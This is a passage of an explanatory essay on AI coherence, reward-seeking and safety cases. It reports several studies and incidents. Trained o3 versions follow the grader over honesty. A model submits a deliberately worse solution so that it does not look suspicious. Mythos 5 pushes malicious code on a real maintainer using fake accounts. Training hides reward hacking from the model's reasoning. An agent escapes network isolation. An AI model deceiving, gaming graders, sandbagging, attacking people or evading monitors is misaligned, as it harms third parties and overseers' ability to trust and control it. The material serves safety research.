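| Always 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 6 or 10, equally often | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 7 or 9, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 8 or 10, equally often | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

The first model is the most consistent of the four, but the tank would burst every time someone filled it to the limit that model stated. The third is the most accurate, though all of its error comes from inconsistency. This measure also differs from coherence as the theorems define it. A model that always gave danger a probability of 30% and safety 80% would have no variance, but a bookmaker could still offer it bets that guaranteed it a loss.

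Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in mid-2025. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about AI safety. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. In every setting, the models' errors became less consistent as they reasoned longer or took more actions, and inconsistency accounted for most of the error on the longest tasks.

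Harder questions take longer to answer, so Hägele and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but much less consistent with one another. Telling models to reason more, however, slightly reduced the inconsistency in all of them except Sonnet 4. Models may therefore reason at length partly because they have already lost track of the problem.

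Among the Qwen3 models, which had up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were no more consistent than those of smaller models, and sometimes less, though this trend was noisy. This difference between easy and hard questions could explain why the preference study found more coherence in capable models, since choosing between two outcomes is a short and fairly easy task.

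In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bigger networks reduced their bias much faster than their variance, meaning they learned where the goal was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. If they are right, incoherence is a serious hazard in itself, and a coherence guarantee for a language model would be worth having.

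Averaging several answers makes a model more consistent. With o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, but the bias stayed the same. If the fourth imaginary model averaged 32 answers, its variance would drop from 1 to about 0.03. Its answer would then be roughly 9 bar nearly every time, which is more accurate than before but still above the limit. Averaging is also little use to an agent whose actions can't be undone.

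The study provides little evidence about wrong objectives, because nearly all its measurements came from tasks with a known right answer. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's behavior and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would come to dominate where developers specify the objective badly, since more capable models would reduce the other errors but not that one.

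### Learning to please the grader

Developers now train models heavily by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores each attempt and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A model might learn to do what the developers want or what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from a model's behavior which of the two it learned.

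Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. Their method worked as follows:

1. Generate thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one thing and the company's leadership prefers the opposite.
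2. Generate a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

If the copies behave differently, each following the grader in its own documents, then beliefs about the grader are causing the behavior. The two authorities need to conflict because a helpful model that learned only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it. In early tests with a single authority, the models often made this kind of inference.

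In one task, the model promised to be honest and then had to break the promise to finish a piece of coding work.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise almost 87% of the time before it had read any of the documents. Believing that graders reward honesty changed its behavior, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred finishing the task.

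The researchers also measured trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions followed the grader over users and developers more often, though the strength of this trend varied across task sets. A different model, gpt-oss-120b, became more than twice as responsive to the grader after training that taught it to cheat on tests.

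A coherent agent's choices should depend on its beliefs about whatever it is trying to maximize. By that standard, the late version of o3 looks more like a coherent agent than the early one, and it seems to maximize the grader's approval. This is an interpretation, since Højmark and colleagues didn't measure coherence directly. But their result is hard to reconcile with the hope that models will become more faithful to their developers' intentions as they become more purposeful.

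If the late version had only absorbed the documents better, its response to the other authorities would probably have increased too. But when the documents set users, leadership and a fictional EU law against one another, the differences changed little over the run. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please one particular authority, and on short coding tasks it identified the right one each time. They can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favored the grader.

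One study changed models' beliefs by training because a model may treat a preference stated in its prompt as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The *Epistemic Traps* experiments put beliefs in the prompt, so they couldn't rule out this kind of reaction.

Højmark and colleagues also retell a case from one of Anthropic's reports on its Mythos models. A model obtained an answer key without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks," a plan well suited to avoiding detection.

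### An attack on a real project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that some models had acted against real people during a test of hacking skills. They had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but they also had internet access. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

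In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the incident, the model described the people it targeted as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model would have stopped if it had known these people were real. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it about the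 maintainer and the limits of its task.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Of the six other models in this comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that it would hurt real people. The result depended partly on the question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

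Mythos 5 also reasoned badly about the evidence. It concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants have the same file, so finding it should have barely changed the odds. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that the models gave when asked about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them the most. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning," probably aimed at finishing the task.

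Part of this failure looks like incoherence, and a model that updated correctly and acted on its answers would have left the maintainer alone. But a coherent agent could have launched the same attack. If it cared a great deal about finishing the task and very little about strangers, it could truthfully say that the attack would hurt someone and then carry it out. Sixteen facts about the victim wouldn't change its mind, but an order might. The biased arguments count against this explanation, since an agent that didn't care about the victim would have little reason to persuade itself that the victim wasn't real. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, and Järviniemi and colleagues had no access to details of the model's training.

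Such a model can make its beliefs and actions consistent either by stopping the attack or by coming to believe that its target is simulated. Mythos 5 moved toward the second as it got further into the task, saying more often that the maintainer wasn't real, although the evidence didn't support this. A check for conflict between its beliefs and actions would have counted this shift as an improvement.

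The researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common the behavior was. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
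| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's perfect record is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 might attack if attacking were easier. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra is also hard to judge, because it stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

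All of these results come from hacking challenges, where a model has some reason to expect the targets to be simulated. They may not apply to other kinds of work.

### When the reasoning looks cleaner

Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on what the models wrote while they worked. Anyone checking a model's coherence would probably do the same, looking for places where its stated reasons conflict with its instructions or actions. A training run at Google shows how this evidence can become misleading.

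Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyzes a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model. In that run, a penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

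If the 26% increase roughly reflects the change in the number of shortcuts, the shortcuts the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned fell by only about 10%. A reviewer who read only the reasoning, and not the solutions, would have thought the model was becoming more honest.

Google compared the run with a similar one in which the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, rather than something unrelated such as a change in how the model writes. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, since reinforcement learning can encourage those by itself.

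## What evidence the remaining assumptions need

People who check a model need evidence beyond its written reasoning, which can mislead them. Suppose a developer who wants to run the valve controller at real plants gives an assessor a proof that the controller is coherent. The assessor can stop looking for mistakes in how it updates its beliefs and chooses its actions, but still needs evidence about its hypotheses, observation model, prior and objective.

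### How a safety case works

Engineers in many industries organize this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and it has since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings. A case for the valve controller might look like this:

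| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1 in 101 of the valves it opens are at dangerous plants |
| Argument | It opens a valve only when its probability of danger is below 1/101, and its probabilities match how often plants are dangerous |
| Evidence | The coherence proof, measured pass rates for inspections, and audits of plants where it chose to open the valve |
| Assumptions | Future plants will resemble the audited ones, and inspections miss faults independently |
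| Known ways it could fail | Several inspections relied on the same broken gauge, or the auditors missed the same faults as the inspectors |

The coherence proof supports only the first half of the argument. The second half needs evidence from plants.

Safety engineers call the entries in the last row defeaters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists defeaters for an example case about AI agents at a company called RobotCorp. One is that two claims about what the AI is unable to do rest on the same indirect test, so a flaw in that test would undermine both. Another is that employees may change their behavior in unforeseeable ways as they keep using the agents. The paper marks this second defeater as open and as one that more evidence or better arguments can't resolve. A case can still be acceptable with an open defeater, especially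 if other safeguards would limit the damage, but a decision-maker should know about it.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI systems become more complex in unexpected ways as they grow more capable, which makes it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

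*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure. After the training team writes its case, someone outside the team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The team also needs a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security hole, undermines the case.

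In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company handles a model during research, internal use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because the company doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm.

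An incident on September 20 tested both safeguards. An agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. The assumption that the agent had no internet access was false, and OpenAI found out because its monitoring didn't depend on that assumption.

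Isolation and monitoring are useful partly because developers can apply them without knowing a model's prior or objective. But once OpenAI's staff start using a model, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI then relies more on the model behaving well, so evidence about the model itself matters more.

### Checking the hypotheses and the observation model

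A Bayesian agent compares its hypotheses only with one another, so it can't tell that all of them are bad. In 2013, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued that good Bayesian practice includes a step outside Bayesian updating, in which people check whether the fitted model could plausibly have produced the data. In one such check, the posterior predictive check, an assessor draws a hypothesis from the posterior, uses it to simulate a dataset as large as the real one, and repeats this many times. The assessor then compares some feature of the simulated datasets with the same feature of the real one.

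The result depends on which feature the assessor picks. The factory agent assumed its 100 machines failed independently, but they all failed together on 1% of days. The average number of failures per day is about one in both the real and the simulated data, so the model passes a check on that average. It fails a check on the number of days with at least one failure, which is between 570 and 700 in nearly all simulated records of 1,000 days but about ten in the real record.

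These checks are lenient because the agent has already fitted its hypotheses to the same data. An assessor can get a stricter test by holding back half of the record and checking the agent's forecasts against that half. Neither method would reliably catch a shared fault that occurs about once in ten years, because a record of 1,000 days has a 76% chance of containing no such fault. A stress test, such as cutting the power to the whole factory, could reveal the fault, but only if somebody suspects that the power matters.

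Accurate forecasts aren't enough if they leave out what matters for safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot approaching a hidden obstacle. If the robot's model has lost track of the obstacle, it predicts a clear path and the robot may not stop in time. Because a planner tends to favor actions whose results its model predicts too optimistically, an assessor should test the model on the actions the planner chooses.

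After deployment, an alarm can watch for data that every hypothesis finds improbable. Low probability alone is a poor trigger, since a gauge with ten million possible readings makes every reading improbable. The alarm needs a rival forecaster for comparison, and it sounds when

(probability the rival gave the data) ÷ (highest probability any hypothesis gave the data) > 1/δ

If one of the hypotheses is true, the chance that this ever happens is at most δ. This bound follows from Ville's inequality, which also protects the true theory in the cautious guardrail.

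Suppose the factory's rival forecaster expects all the machines to fail on 1% of days and none to fail on the others. If the first total failure comes on day 100, the record has a probability of about 0.004 under the rival's forecast and about 10^−243 under the best independent failure rate. The alarm sounds only after the factory has lost $1 million.

None of these methods can choose between hypotheses that agree about everything observed so far and disagree about an action nobody has tried.

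An assessor can often test an observation model more directly. To check how often dangerous plants pass inspection, the assessor can send inspectors to plants known to be dangerous. But it is hard to find plants whose faults resemble the ones inspectors will meet later.

### Varying the prior

Some priors are measurable frequencies, such as the share of similar plants that turned out to be dangerous. When no such data exist, an assessor can do a sensitivity analysis, which means stating a range of defensible priors and checking whether the decision changes within it.

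If experts can defend any prior probability of danger from 0.10 to 0.50, a clean report leaves the controller with a posterior between 0.022 and 0.17, and the valve stays shut across that range. If they can only narrow the prior to between 0.01 and 0.30, the decision changes at a prior of about 0.048, so more evidence about the prior would be useful.

The assessor should also vary the inputs together, because errors too small to matter alone can combine to open the valve.

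Sensitivity analysis can't determine which prior in the range is right or find a hypothesis that every prior in the range leaves out. For an agent whose hypotheses are computer programs, experts have no practical way to give a range of probabilities for each one. They could instead allow very large changes to the whole prior, but then almost any conclusion might follow from some prior in the range.

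### Finding out what a system pursues

To check an objective, an assessor has to find out what people want and what the system maximizes. The assessor can study what people want through elicitation, which means asking them structured questions about their preferences. Plant operators could say what chance of an accident they would accept in return for opening a valve. But answers depend on how the question is asked. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often chose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. Asking in several ways can expose such conflicts, but it won't reveal a consequence that none of the people questioned has thought of.

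Even a perfect account of what people want doesn't show that a trained model pursues those goals. Auditors can look for other objectives. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed; it could send the model questions but couldn't see its internal workings or training data.

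That makes access important for any outside audit. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

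Auditors can also create situations where pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a proxy for it require different actions. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent that learned a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The experiments that gave OpenAI's o3 conflicting beliefs about its grader and its developers used the same principle.

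Such tests cover only the proxies that somebody thinks of. A model will pass if its objective agrees with the intended one in every test, and it may also pass if it detects the test and behaves as intended only then. A clean audit is better evidence if the auditors have shown that they can find objectives that other people deliberately planted in similar models.

### How many trials are enough

An assessor might prefer to ignore the inputs and watch what the system does. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives

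p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain, this is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which would require a prior.

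The assessor needs about 300 plants with open valves, none of them dangerous, to show that fewer than 1 in 101 such plants are dangerous. This is feasible, and nobody gets hurt if auditors examine each plant before anyone opens its valve. If 7.9% of them were dangerous, as the original agent believed about plants that pass one inspection, the auditors would more likely than not find a dangerous one among the first nine.

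Showing that a failure rate is no higher than one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one fails. Zhao and colleagues consider a target of one fatal accident per 10 billion miles for self-driving cars. By the same rule, showing that cars meet this target would take 30 billion miles without a fatal accident. Waymo, which operates self-driving taxis, had driven just over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads by 2020.

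Two papers from 1993 made this limit well known. In one, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered aircraft software that must fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours of flawless operation, or about 340,000 years for one machine. A thousand copies tested at once would still need about 340 years. Butler and Finelli also examined running several independently written versions of a program so that the system keeps working when one fails. The calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently, which would take an infeasible amount of testing to confirm.

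Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. If an assessor starts with no strong opinion about the failure rate, then after n trials without a failure,

probability that the next m trials also succeed ≈ n ÷ (n + m)

A system that has passed 3 million trials therefore has about an even chance of getting through another 3 million without a failure. Its chance of getting through a billion is only 0.3%, which matters for AI systems that answer questions from very many people. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing can't establish how reliable such systems are, not that they must be unreliable.

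All these figures assume that the trials resemble real use. Suppose a system never fails under the tested conditions but fails 10% of the time under others, which make up 1% of real use. It would fail once in a thousand uses, and 3 million trials under the tested conditions wouldn't reveal it. An AI system that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested creates this difference between trials and real use by itself.

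The trials also have to be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds that a clean record can eventually make an assessor less confident. In a simplified example, an assessor is 90% sure that a system's trials are independent, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure. The assessor gives the other 10% to the possibility that the system either always succeeds or always fails, with even odds. One success raises confidence in independence to about 95%. But a system with independent trials should fail now and then, so confidence drops to 87% after 10,000 straight successes and 11% after 50,000, whereas a few isolated failures would have ruled out the alternative.

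### Borrowing confidence from a prior

Testing alone can't demonstrate very low failure rates, so assessors combine it with prior knowledge. They rarely know enough to justify a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires much less. An assessor might state only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some engineering goal ε. The method then finds the least reassuring result among all priors consistent with that statement.

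With no failures in n trials, the worst prior puts all the good possibilities exactly at ε, where a clean record is least likely, and all the bad ones just above the required limit p, where it is most likely. The assessor's confidence that the rate is within the limit is then at least

θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Take a required limit of one in a million and an engineering goal of one in ten million.

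| Confidence beforehand that the goal is met | Trials without failure for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs about a quarter as many trials as the 3/n rule requires. One who starts out 95% confident needs none, so the conclusion rests entirely on the prior.

That starting confidence needs its own justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how many similar systems, developed and verified in similar ways, turned out to be free of safety faults after long use, with some allowance for poor data. They also suggest concentrating on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings a car to a stop, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. A coherence proof could raise the starting confidence by ruling out errors of reasoning, but the increase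 should be small if most failures come from the inputs, as the bugs in verified software suggest. There is also no long record of advanced AI systems with such proofs to show how often these systems fail.

Developers can also extend a system's use in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which each stage of safe operation supports a somewhat larger one. The stages may have to be small, because by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 3 million successes give 99% confidence in only about the next 30,000 uses. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculates worst-case figures for the chance that future operation will be free of failures. When developers release a new version of the system,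 they have to argue that it is no worse than the old one before they can count the old record.

### Assessing the cautious guardrail

An assessor could apply these methods to the guardrail that Bengio and his coauthors propose, which blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too much harm. But some of the evidence doesn't exist yet. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* leaves the process for producing data about harm to future work. It also lists as an open problem how to turn a safety rule in ordinary language into something the guardrail can estimate. Bengio and his coauthors hope that partial theories, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong, might remove the need for a single theory that correctly describes the whole world.

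The table adds one practical assumption, that the agent can't act without the guardrail's approval.

| Assumption | Evidence available now | How its failure would show | Would it show before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true theory is among the hypotheses | The proposed language can express known scientific theories, but nobody can list what is missing | Every theory finds the data improbable | Only if the missing hazard leaves earlier signs |
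| The cutoff α is low enough to keep the true theory in the set | Simulations in which the designers choose the truth | Harm follows an action that every theory in the set rated as safe | In simulations, yes; in use, probably not |
| The estimated probabilities are close to the exact ones | Early work on neural networks that estimate posteriors in smaller problems | Estimates differ from exact answers, or testers find a dangerous action that the network approves | Often in small problems, but not reliably in large ones |
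| The harm variable means actual harm | None yet for a full system | Independent auditors find harm that the record omits | Yes, if the recorder first fails in a safe trial |
| The risk limit for each action keeps the total risk acceptable | Calculations for a known number of actions | The forecast total exceeds the limit, or accidents accumulate | Yes, if the risk estimates are right and someone adds them up |
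| The guardrail permits enough useful actions | The exploding bandit game, where a very low α blocked almost everything | The guardrail blocks actions that people know are safe | Yes, although people may then loosen it or switch it off |
| The agent can't bypass the guardrail | Attempts by testers to break the isolation, and records of past escapes | Monitoring detects an action that nobody approved | Sometimes, if people can stop the agent quickly enough |
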